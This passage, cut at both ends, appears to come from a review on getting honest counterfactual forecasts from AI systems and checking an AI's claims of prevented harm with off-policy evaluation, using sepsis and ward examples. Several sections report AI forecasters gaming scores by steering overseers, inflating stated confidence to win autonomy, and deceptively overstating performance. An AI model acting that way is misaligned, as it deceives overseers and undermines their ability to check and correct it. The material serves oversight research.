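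Chen and Kash's solution is to give every option some chance of being taken and to adjust the score for that chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give a simple version. If the overseer takes option j with probability φⱼ, the AI's ordinary score for that option, sⱼ, is divided by φⱼ. The expected total is then

Σ φⱼ × (sⱼ / φⱼ) = Σ sⱼ

The probabilities cancel, so the AI's expected total score is the same as if the overseer had tried every option and scored every forecast. The AI therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice.

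In the example, suppose the overseer takes the higher-rated option nine times in ten and the other option one time in ten. The AI's expected losses are:

| How the overseer chooses and scores | Honest report | A reported as 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher-rated option | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, ordinary scores | 0.221 | 0.098 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, scores divided by the chance | 0.2875 | 0.601 |

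Randomising alone does not remove the AI's incentive to lie (second row), because the overseer tests the false forecast for A in only one case in ten. Dividing the loss in those cases by 0.1 makes each count ten times as much, and the lie then more than doubles the expected loss.

Chen and Kash prove that every strictly proper rule in this setting divides part of the score by the chance that the overseer takes the option. They assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, regardless of risk, which is a strong assumption when the chance is small. If the overseer takes the lower-rated option, A, once in a hundred cases, a single success for A after a forecast of 4% gives a loss of 0.96² / 0.01, or about 92. Under the ordinary rule, no loss can exceed 1. Hudson points out that training an AI this way takes more data as the chance shrinks, because the cases that expose a false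 forecast become rarer.

Getting honest estimates this way also makes the overseer's decisions worse. Taking B one time in ten lowers the success rate from 60% to 54.5%. On a hospital ward, this means giving some patients a treatment that everyone expects to be worse, and Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions even with a small probability. If the overseer announces that every option has a chance of being chosen but would never take the worst one, the original problem returns. According to Wang and Pfeiffer, forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities in advance, but they must trust that none of them is zero.

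The overseer may not need to randomise when several forecasters report at the same time. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a setting in which none of them knows what the others will say, so each is already unsure which decision will follow. A single AI that knows how the overseer will respond to its forecast would not have this uncertainty.

Even honest forecasts would leave the fraction of patients harmed unknown, just as a trial does. An AI that believes a treatment harms nobody could give the same forecast for each option as an AI that believes it harms 10% of patients, so no score based on outcomes could reward one belief over the other.

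### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids randomising by using two or more AIs and scoring each against the others. With two, each AI's score is its rival's loss minus its own. If their forecasts for the chosen option are r₁ and r₂, the first AI can expect

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

The term p(1 − p) cancels because it is the same for both AIs. An AI no longer gains an advantage over its rival when the overseer takes a predictable option, and can gain one only by being more accurate.

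For each option, the overseer uses the more favourable forecast, then takes the option that looks best. Suppose both AIs report A as 4%. The overseer takes B and both score zero. If one of them switches to an honest 60%, the overseer takes A, and the honest AI gains 0.56², or about 0.31, from its rival. An AI also loses by exaggerating. If it reports B as 90%, the overseer takes B, and the AI loses about 0.72 to a rival that said 5%. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no AI can do better by changing its own forecasts, the overseer takes the best option and every AI reports honestly on it.

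When two AIs disagree, an overseer may find it hard to keep ignoring the more pessimistic forecast. Hudson shows that averaging the two forecasts also works if the overseer's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can provide the guarantee. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

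The proof assumes that every AI has the true probabilities. In practice, the AIs might have different information or share the same mistake. If two copies of one model both wrongly estimate that A succeeds 4% of the time, both will score zero, and neither will have a reason to correct the other.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A model trained in the usual way learned to steer the simulated overseer towards predictable actions. Its forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the overseer's results stopped improving. With competitive training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the overseer's results kept improving. Competitive training also removed the steering from models that had already learned it, and did so faster than just removing the incentive to steer. Hudson acknowledges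 that the method needs testing in more complex environments and with real data.

Competition gives only limited protection against false forecasts for the option not taken. Suppose B succeeds 50% of the time and one AI reports 5%. Its rival could report 61%, so that the overseer takes B, and would gain about 0.19 because its forecast would be off by 11 points instead of 45. This threat discourages large errors about options that are nearly as good as the best one. But in the original example B succeeds only 5% of the time, so a rival would have to overstate it by more than 55 points to get the overseer to take it. The rival would therefore gain nothing by exposing a false forecast for B anywhere between 0% and 60%. Competing AIs could report that choosing A prevented 60 failures in 100, or almost none, and receive the same reward.

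Hudson offers two ways to close this gap. In the first, the overseer takes any option on which the AIs disagree, but the slightest forecasting error would then lead to arbitrary choices. In the second, the overseer chooses at random among only those options that would be acceptable if the truth were known. An AI then does strictly better by forecasting those options honestly, and the overseer never has to take a disastrous action. But the forecasts for disastrous options remain unchecked, and those are the forecasts an AI would cite when claiming to have prevented a disaster.

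### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect what happens after the overseer has chosen. If an AI says that a patient will probably die, staff may try less hard to save them. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the true probability drift towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability

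Here α measures the forecast's influence on the outcome. Under squared-error scoring, an AI scores best by overstating the probability of whichever outcome is already more likely, because that makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of death and α is 0.4. The AI scores best by forecasting 80%, which raises the patient's actual risk to 68%, while an honest forecast would have left it at 60%.

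Chan proves that no strictly proper scoring rule prevents this, except when the original probability is exactly 50% or the outcome is certain. Penalties for failing an audit help. If the expected penalty equals the squared distance between the forecast and the original probability, the AI's best forecast in the example falls from 80% to about 63%. The AI does best by forecasting honestly if the overseer replaces the accuracy score with a fixed reward and relies on the audit penalty.

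Chan sees two difficulties with audits. It is unclear how to penalise an algorithm, and the auditor must be able to recognise a false forecast, which may look as plausible as the truth. For claims about what would have happened otherwise, recognising a false forecast is the overseer's original problem.

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response removes much of this influence, because a forecast usually changes the outcome by changing the response. But the options must be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying which dish to order at each. A forecast of a disappointing meal could lead the professor to order something cheap, which would help the forecast come true. "Usual care" has the same weakness when used as a baseline. If it leaves open how often nurses check on the patient, a pessimistic forecast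 can change the care the patient receives.

### When the AI has a stake in the decision

All the schemes so far assume that the AI cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who also care what the decision-maker does. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor books it.

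Suppose the mayor books the hall when the forecast for rain is at least 50%, and the booking is worth 0.04 to the forecaster on the same scale as the squared-error score. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%, reporting 50% worsens their expected score by 0.1² = 0.01 but secures the booking, which is worth 0.04. The forecaster benefits from lying whenever their true belief is less than 20 percentage points below the threshold.

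Boutilier proposes adding a payment that cancels the forecaster's interest. The mayor could pay an extra 0.04 whenever the ceremony goes to the park, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer either place. This works only if the mayor knows how much the booking is worth. If the mayor's estimate is 0.01 too low, the forecaster still gains by lying when its belief is less than 10 points below the threshold. Boutilier derives limits on the damage such errors can do and suggests making the penalty for inaccuracy steepest near the threshold, where a small lie can change the decision.

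It rains or stays dry whatever the mayor decides, so the forecast always gets a score. In a hospital, however, the overseer would have to deal with both the AI's stake in the decision and the missing outcome. Competition between AIs would not solve this if they all had an incentive to favor the same decision, because they could all exaggerate its benefits by the same amount and all score zero.

An AI can acquire such a stake through training if its developers reward it for completing tasks without asking for help. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study systems that let an AI act once its stated confidence is high enough. A coding agent, for instance, might have to say that it is 92% confident in a change before making it. They write the AI's payoff as

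V = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R

where S is the accuracy score for reporting confidence r when the true chance of success is p, q(r) is the probability that the overseer approves, and R is the reward for doing the task. The weights w_C and w_A set how much the AI's training emphasises accuracy and autonomy.

If the overseer approves everything at or above a threshold t, the AI gains by inflating its confidence to t whenever w_A × R exceeds w_C × (t − p)², where p is the true chance of success. With a threshold of 90%, an accuracy weight (w_C) of 1 and an approved task worth 0.09 (w_A × R), the AI will report 90% for any task with a true chance of success between 60% and 90%. If the tasks' true chances are spread evenly over that range, a quarter of the tasks will fail, although the AI's stated confidence implies that only a tenth will.

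Replacing the threshold with a gradual rule doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the chance of approval rises in direct proportion to stated confidence and each task is worth 1, the AI overstates its confidence by w_A / (2w_C), unless its stated confidence reaches 100% first. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sharp threshold is the best rule for the overseer even though the AI exaggerates. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so one half as large takes about four times as many cases to find.

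Their main result is that an AI can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval, if some tasks are beyond what it can do reliably. It can have any two of the three:

- An AI that chooses the best action and reports honestly must sometimes ask for permission.
- An AI that chooses the best action and never asks must exaggerate its confidence on the harder tasks.
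- An AI that reports honestly and never asks must settle for safer, less useful actions.

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on language models using Best-of-N, a method that draws several answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. The results supported all five of their hypotheses across 540 configurations, and did so again when they repeated the experiment on two more families of openly available models. The effects were large, though they warn that the way they calculated the largest ones exaggerates them. Because the experimenters chose the reward, the results show how a preference for autonomy affects stated confidence, but not how much any particular commercial model exaggerates.

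There are signs that ordinary training can also weaken the link between a model's internal information and its output. Lovén and colleagues cite research in which language models had internal states that tracked their uncertainty, and other research in which training on human preferences made stated confidence less accurate. Overseers of counterfactual claims always see only part of what happened. Lovén and colleagues also cite a proof by Lang and colleagues (2024) that when human judges have such a partial view, training on human preferences can produce models that deceptively inflate their performance.

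### What behaviour reveals about the harm an AI expects

An overseer who doubts an AI's reports could try to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how much this can reveal, assuming the AI acts as though it had an internal causal model of the world. One of its theorems bounds the harm the AI itself expects from a decision.

For a binary outcome such as survival, the correct limits on the AI's estimate are the same as Kallus's bounds on the true fraction of patients harmed, in the case where no patient characteristics are recorded. If a treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, the AI may expect it to harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients.

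The paper prints a different formula, which does not match the paper's own definition of harm. That formula gives the range for the share of people who would do well under both decisions. Here the range would be 30% to 50%, although only 20% of treated patients die.

An AI can have exact survival rates with and without the treatment and still estimate either that the treatment harms nobody or that every death under treatment is a harm. Watching it choose the treatment repeatedly wouldn't show which estimate it had made.

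To use the bounds, the overseer needs to know the average outcome under both decisions, for example from a trial. The overseer must also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match those averages. That assumption may be reasonable for an AI that learned by trying both decisions many times in the same setting. If its beliefs about each survival rate could be wrong by five percentage points, the upper limit rises from 20% to 25%.

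The bounds can expose some false reports. If an AI reports that it expects the treatment to harm 30% of patients, either it is misreporting its belief or its belief about average survival is wrong. A report of 1% or 15% would pass the check. If the AI has learned to pursue something other than survival, such as a laboratory result that usually goes with it, its idea of harm will differ from the overseer's. The overseer would then need to know how closely the two measures agree.

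Inferences from behaviour become weaker when circumstances change. The paper describes an AI that has learned the effects of a treatment in patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. On average, 60% do well with the treatment and 40% without it. The AI then has to advise patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper constructs two internal models that agree on everything in the original data but disagree about these new patients:

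| Do well once blood pressure is fixed | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First internal model | 80% | 20% |
| Second internal model | 40% | 80% |

An AI using the first model would recommend the treatment and say that withholding it does great harm. An AI using the second would say the opposite. Both could be sincere and have perfect records on the original patients. The paper also proves that if an AI learns that something in its environment has changed, but not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Good performance on one ward is therefore weak evidence for an AI's counterfactual claims on another.

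### When the AI wants to act on its own estimate

The stakes are highest when an AI wants to do something drastic, such as overriding a clinician, and says that waiting would lead to serious harm. An overseer might let the AI act alone whenever it expects to prevent more than a certain amount of harm. This rule would be weaker than one based on the AI's confidence that an action will succeed. Exaggerating the chance of success makes the AI somewhat less accurate, because the overseer can later check whether the action succeeded. But no one can observe what would have happened if the AI had waited. In Lovén and colleagues' formula, the accuracy weight on that part of the claim is effectively zero, so an AI rewarded for acting could report whatever figure clears the threshold.

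This is a reason to make the AI ask first, even if it is usually right. A clinician who reviews the request can look for alternatives that the AI left out and for facts missing from the records. Both solutions that Lovén and colleagues propose give up full autonomy to keep useful actions and honest confidence. But an AI that loses its reward whenever a clinician refuses still has a reason to exaggerate in the request.

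Requiring approval can lead to deaths that would not have occurred if the AI had acted alone. If a patient deteriorates at night and the AI has correctly identified the cause, the patient may die while the AI waits for an answer. The hospital can record how long each request took and how often clinicians agreed, but the number of deaths caused by waiting is another counterfactual that has to be estimated. The overseer shouldn't rely on the AI alone for this estimate, because a high figure would support giving the AI more freedom to act.

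## Estimating an untried policy from records of past decisions

An overseer who can't take the AI's estimate on trust can try to reproduce it from the ward's records of patients whom clinicians treated. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from records of decisions made under another. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the usual reason for doing it, which is that a randomised trial is the ideal way for a doctor to test a new treatment but can be slow, expensive or unethical.

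The methods below all need overlap and assume that there is no hidden confounding.

### Reweighting past cases

The earliest methods use importance sampling, which counts a recorded case more heavily the more the new policy favours the recorded action compared with the old one. Each case i gets a weight

wᵢ = (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy took it)

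and the estimated policy value is

V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ yᵢ

where n is the number of recorded cases and yᵢ is the outcome, here 1 for survival and 0 for death.

Suppose the ward has records of 1,000 patients. Clinicians treated 100 of them, and 80 of those 100 survived. The AI would treat everyone, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10 and counts as ten patients, while each untreated patient gets a weight of 0 / 0.9 = 0. The estimated survival rate is 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 80%, which is the AI's figure.

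The other 900 records contribute nothing to this estimate. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted records, and the usual formula for it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (100 × 10²) = 100

With 100 patients and a survival rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points. Survival under the AI's policy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and the 77% for usual care is well inside that range, so the records can't confirm the three-point gain. Once the smaller uncertainty about usual care is included, the records are compatible with a change in survival between a loss of 4.5 points and a gain of 10.5. The ward would need about 6,200 patients' records, instead of 1,000, to reduce the margin of error on the gain to three points.

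The 8-point margin comes from weighted importance sampling, a version of the formula that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If clinicians had happened to treat 110 patients and 88 had survived, the plain formula would give 88%, even though 80% of treated patients survived. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 880 / 1,100 = 80%. The plain formula's margin is about 17 points because it is sensitive to how many patients happened to get the treatment. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) uses the weighted version because it is more stable. It has a small bias that disappears as the number of records grows.

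In practice, the chance of treatment differs between patients. Suppose half of the 1,000 are over 75, and clinicians treated 80 of the 500 younger patients but only 20 of the 500 older ones. The weights are then 6.25 for the younger treated patients and 25 for the older ones. If 70 of the younger and 10 of the older survived, the estimate is

(70 × 6.25 + 10 × 25) / 1,000 = 69%

Although 80 of the 100 treated patients survived, that 80% survival rate describes a mostly younger group that clinicians selected. The effective sample size also falls from 100 to 64 because the estimate depends so heavily on 20 people.

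Analysts often cap large weights to make an estimate steadier. Capping them at 10 in this example raises the weighted estimate from 69% to 77% and the effective sample size from 64 to 96. The estimate looks more precise, but it has moved back towards the result for the younger patients. One safeguard is to repeat the calculation without the cap, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026).

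### A series of decisions

Treatment usually involves more than one decision. A case is then informative only to the extent that its whole sequence of actions is one the new policy might have produced, so the weights multiply:

w = Π [ new policy's probability of action aₜ in condition sₜ / old policy's probability of the same ]

where sₜ is the patient's condition at step t and the product runs over every step. If clinicians chose the AI's action half the time at each step, about 31 of the 1,000 patients would match the AI's policy after five steps, each with a weight of 32. After ten steps there would be about one, with a weight of 1,024. The plain formula would put survival at 102% if that patient lived and at zero if they died.

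Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, encountered this problem in real records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They trained a policy to choose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of the 3,855 patients whose records they kept for testing, only 25 on average had received the policy's choice at every step. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients' treatment at every step.

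The 25 matching patients were also unusual. They stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay leaves fewer chances for the policy and the clinicians to disagree. Under one method, the best policy appeared to be never treating anyone. The only records that matched it came from patients who had received neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs because they were less ill.

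Close agreement between the two policies doesn't help much if the sequence is long. If nine actions in ten match, only about one sequence in 200 will match for 50 steps. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* reports 2026 tests on simulated control tasks in which importance sampling was unreliable even though 90% of the recorded actions came from the policy being evaluated.

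Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate policies that stay close to what clinicians already do, and policies that allow several treatments for the same condition, because more records will then match the policy. For an overseer checking an AI's claims, records might be enough if the AI changes one decision per hospital stay, but almost useless if it changes ten.

### Predicting outcomes instead

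The direct method uses a statistical model in place of weights. An analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome from a patient's characteristics and treatment, predicts what would happen to each recorded patient under the new policy, and averages the predictions:

V = (1/n) × Σ q(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

Here q is the model's prediction, xᵢ describes patient i, and π(xᵢ) is the action the new policy would take for that patient.

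These estimates vary less than importance sampling estimates, but a model will produce a prediction for any patient, including kinds of patient whom clinicians never treated. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, point out that the model's error is hard to measure from the data. Gottesman and colleagues' model of sepsis gave their policy a value so high that it implied no deaths and much shorter stays, although 21% of the patients had actually died.

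Fitted Q-evaluation is a way of predicting outcomes over a series of decisions. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected final outcome for a patient in condition s who gets action a now and the new policy's actions from then on. The calculation works backwards from the end. Suppose the ward AI would treat every patient on two successive days:

1. Among patients treated on day two, 90% of those who were stable that morning survived, as did 60% of those who were unstable.
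2. Two thirds of the patients treated on day one were stable the next morning.
3. The estimated survival for treatment on both days is therefore ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60% = 80%.

No patient in the records needs to have had treatment on both days, because the method joins the first day of some patients' stays to the second day of others'. This is its main advantage over importance sampling, which can use only whole sequences. For longer stays, the analyst repeats the update

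Q(s, a) ← average of [ r + Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

over the recorded cases in which a patient in condition s got action a. Here r is any outcome that counts at that step, and s′ is the patient's next condition. When there are too many possible conditions to average over one by one, a neural network or another model estimates the averages.

Joining records from different stays works only if the recorded condition captures everything in a patient's past that affects their future. If treatment on day one causes kidney damage that nobody records, stable patients who were treated that day will do worse on day two than stable patients who weren't, and the 90% estimate will be too high.

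Many AI systems that learn treatment policies contain a Q-function, which they use to choose actions. An overseer should not accept its values as an evaluation of the policy, because training tends to push them too high. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that, in a stroke registry, these values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The sepsis study that reran its analysis without capped weights also kept evaluation separate from the Q-function used to choose actions. It trained three new evaluation models for each policy and averaged their predictions.

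### Combining weights and predictions

Doubly robust estimation starts with the direct method and uses the weights to correct its errors:

V = (1/n) × Σ [ q(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + wᵢ × (yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The term in round brackets is the model's error on the action aᵢ that the patient received. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of patients on the ward would survive with treatment. It predicts 90 survivors among the 100 treated patients, but 80 survived. The correction is 10 × (80 − 90) / 1,000, or minus 10 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

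The doubly robust estimate is also correct when the model is accurate but the recorded chance of treatment is wrong. If someone mistakenly records that chance as one in five, each treated patient gets a weight of 5, and the plain importance sampling estimate falls to 40%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 80% because the accurate model leaves no error to correct.

| Model's prediction | Weight | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
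|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (right) | 10 (right) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% (wrong) | 10 (right) | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% (right) | 5 (wrong) | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 90% | 40% | 85% |

A doubly robust estimate approaches the true value as the number of records grows if either the outcome model or the action probabilities are correct. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) restates this general condition. Both may be wrong, as in the last row, and hidden confounding would usually make both wrong. Taufiq adds that doubly robust estimates still depend on the weights, so they too vary widely when the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

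### How the methods compare in tests

Researchers can check these methods in simulations, where they can run the new policy and measure how well it does. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found that no method was clearly best. A hybrid that combines fitted Q-evaluation with importance weights came within 10% of the best method in 30.0% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone and 4.7% for the most successful method based purely on importance sampling.

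In a comparison closer to medicine, Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies for a simulated version of sepsis and estimated the value of each from 10,000 recorded patients. They then compared the ranking by estimated value with the ranking by true value, using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
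| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulating patients with a model learned from the records | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |
| The learning algorithm's own values | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method did worse than either of the two methods it combines, despite its better guarantee. But it did better than both on a small navigation task in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where its typical error was 0.17, compared with 0.64 for importance sampling and 2.9 for the direct method.

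The ranking in the table helps someone choose among policies, but an overseer checking a claim of 80% against 77% needs accurate values. The learned model in Tang and Wiens's test scored almost every policy near zero, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival, but still put them in roughly the right order. Unlike real clinicians, the simulated clinicians in the test also chose treatments at random, so the records covered every action well.

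Later work shows how much fitted Q-evaluation depends on this coverage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes an experiment on discounts in which the records came from a single policy that gave every action some chance of being chosen. The rank correlation for fitted Q-evaluation was −0.04, no better than guessing. With records from the policy already in use, it was −0.33. The best policy would have led mostly to situations that the recorded policies almost never reached, so randomising the actions did not produce the necessary data. Importance sampling and doubly robust estimation also did badly, with an effective sample size of about 1.5 out of 500 sequences.

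Records from a mixture of past policies helped both kinds of method, raising the effective sample size to about 57 for policies that resembled part of the mixture. This suggests that a hospital may learn more from the records of several wards with different practices than from a larger number of records from one ward with a single protocol, provided the patients are comparable.

Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, tested the methods on a simulated debt collector with a million loans. They compared four policies for contacting borrowers, one of which was to visit them at home. The doubly robust 90% intervals for the home-visit policy contained its true value in 17 or 18 of 20 runs without hidden confounding, but in only 2 of 20 with it.

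Even without hidden confounding, the doubly robust method identified the best of the four policies in only 12 of 20 runs in one version of the simulation and 15 of 20 in the other. The best two policies differed by $13 to $15 per decision, while the intervals around their estimates were $60 to $86 wide. The ward AI's three-point gain is also small compared with the uncertainty around it.

Prado and colleagues also found that several methods could agree almost exactly and all be wrong by a fifth. In their simpler tests, all the methods used the same table of borrower categories, which made the calculations algebraically equivalent. The same equivalence appears in the ward example with two age groups, where treated survival was 87.5% among younger patients and 50% among older ones. A direct method that averages those two rates gets 69%, the same as reweighting. So when an AI reports that three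 methods support its figure, the three may be equivalent calculations.

### When the AI made the recorded decisions

Suppose the ward hands these decisions over to the AI. Over the next year it treats all 1,000 new patients, and 800 survive. The AI estimates that only 770 would have survived under usual care, which treats one patient in ten. To check this from the new records, an overseer has to estimate survival under usual care. Each recorded patient gets a weight of 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, so the plain formula gives 0.1 × 800 / 1,000 = 8%, while the weighted version gives 80%. Since actual survival was 80%, the plain formula implies that the AI raised survival by 72 percentage points, and the weighted version implies that it made no difference.

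Neither result is meaningful, because the records include no untreated patients. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the plain formula falls short by exactly the average outcome that the missing actions would have contributed. Here that is the 69 points of usual care's survival rate that come from patients it leaves untreated. More data of the same kind would not reduce the error. A direct method or fitted Q-evaluation would still produce a number, but it would come from the model's assumptions about untreated patients.

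Human decisions can leave the same gap. Clinicians treat nearly all of the sickest sepsis patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Gottesman and colleagues found that learning algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients, because the records contained poor results for aggressive treatment and none for the alternative.

The overseer could use records from before the AI took over, if the patients and the rest of their care haven't changed much since. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) proposes borrowing data from other settings, which here might be hospitals that still withhold the treatment. The overseer would then have to assume that patients there respond similarly.

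If the AI treats only patients whose risk score is above a cut-off, comparing patients just above it with those just below it shows what the treatment does at that level of risk, because the two groups are nearly alike. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator on this idea. But the comparison doesn't extend to patients far above the cut-off, who may be the ones counted as saved in the AI's estimate.

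### What an overseer should require

The simplest way to avoid this gap is to plan what to record before the AI starts making decisions. Sachdeva and colleagues say each entry needs the situation, the action, the outcome and the policy's probability of choosing that action. Clinicians don't record such probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them from how often clinicians made the same choice for similar patients. An AI can log them exactly, as in Saito and colleagues' data from a Japanese fashion site, which include the probability of showing each item in each position.

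Logged probabilities are of little use if they are always 1, so the AI also needs to choose at random in some cases. Prado and colleagues randomised 8% of eligible decisions, which lowered the collector's score by about 0.5%. Estimates from the randomised decisions avoided the large error that hidden confounding had caused, though their intervals were about three times as wide. On a ward, the AI should randomise only for patients whose clinicians consider both options acceptable, so the records will support claims only about those patients.

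Designers can make the randomised cases more informative by choosing the probability of each action carefully. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a recommendation system with 10,000 possible items and evaluated a policy that would show only the ten best. Recording 1,000 choices among the ten most promising items gave as accurate an estimate as recording 100,000 choices among all 10,000. This works when designers know roughly which policy they will want to evaluate. If they know nothing about the policy or the outcomes, giving every action an equal probability protects best against the worst case. An overseer who wants to check claims of prevented harm knows in advance that the records must include enough cases of the baseline action.

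Before looking at any estimate, the overseer should check how well the records overlap with the policy by counting the recorded cases of each action for each type of patient, then looking at the largest weights and the effective sample size. The overseer can also quickly check that the average weight is close to 1. In the year when the AI treated everyone, the average was 0.1, a sign that the records covered only a tenth of what usual care would have done. Analysts often drop patients who have no counterpart in the records, but *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this usually changes the population that the estimate describes. For example, an AI that drops patients over 80 can make claims only about the remaining patients.

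The overseer should also ask for several estimates that rely on different assumptions. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, a doubly robust method made the learned policy look better than the clinicians. This apparent advantage disappeared under a form of importance sampling that used no model, which suggested that the model had overestimated the policy's value. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting several estimators along with simple clinical baselines. It treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic that does not test the assumptions they share.

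Simple baselines can also expose a misleading argument. A developer might show that patients survived most often when their clinicians gave the dose the AI would have recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their learned policy, but also found much the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends small doses will appear to do well.

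Every estimate needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in any fitted model. When Prado and colleagues kept their outcome model fixed and varied only the borrowers, the direct method's intervals were about $1 wide. Without hidden confounding, they contained the true value in at most 2 of 20 runs. When they refitted the model each time, the intervals were roughly $60 to $86 wide and contained the true value in 18 or 19 of 20. A very narrow interval from a model is therefore a reason to ask how the analyst calculated it.

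Finally, the AI's developers should settle the analysis before they see the results. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes evaluation across studies as largely inconsistent and calls for a standard benchmark. Without a standard, developers can choose the estimator, the patient groups, the follow-up period and the cap on the weights. Prado and colleagues chose their main analyses in advance and labelled the ones they added later. A hospital could do the same by giving the overseer the plan before anyone extracts the outcomes. In the example with two age groups, a developer who chose the cap after seeing the results could raise the estimate from 69% to 77%. The policy would then look as good as usual care, even though eight more patients in every hundred would die under it.

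## Testing those estimates for hidden differences between patients

Doctors treat sicker patients differently, and sicker patients die more often whatever anyone does, so a difference in illness can look like an effect of treatment. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate among both severely and mildly ill patients, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
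|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| **Everyone** | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but in the totals it appears to nearly double the death rate. An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can avoid this mistake by comparing patients who were equally ill. With only the totals, the analyst can't make that comparison or see that anything is wrong. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistic can verify that the records include every factor of this kind, so researchers have to rely on what clinicians know about the disease.

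The same bias can make a treatment look better than it is, as it would on the hospital ward if clinicians had picked the strongest patients for treatment.

An analysis can hide differences between patients even when the data record them. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters with similar measurements and trained a treatment policy that used only a patient's cluster. Patients in the same cluster therefore got the same recommendation, even if they needed different treatment. When the researchers repeated the clustering from four different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

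### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over this problem began with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, October 2018), which presented a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The researchers trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at an American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They scored each survival as +100 and each death as −100. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated a value of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI's. If 84.5 is read as a plain average, about 8% of patients would die under the AI's policy, compared with the 16% who did die in the test hospitals. That would be an extraordinary gain, since according to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had all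 failed for 10 to 15 years.

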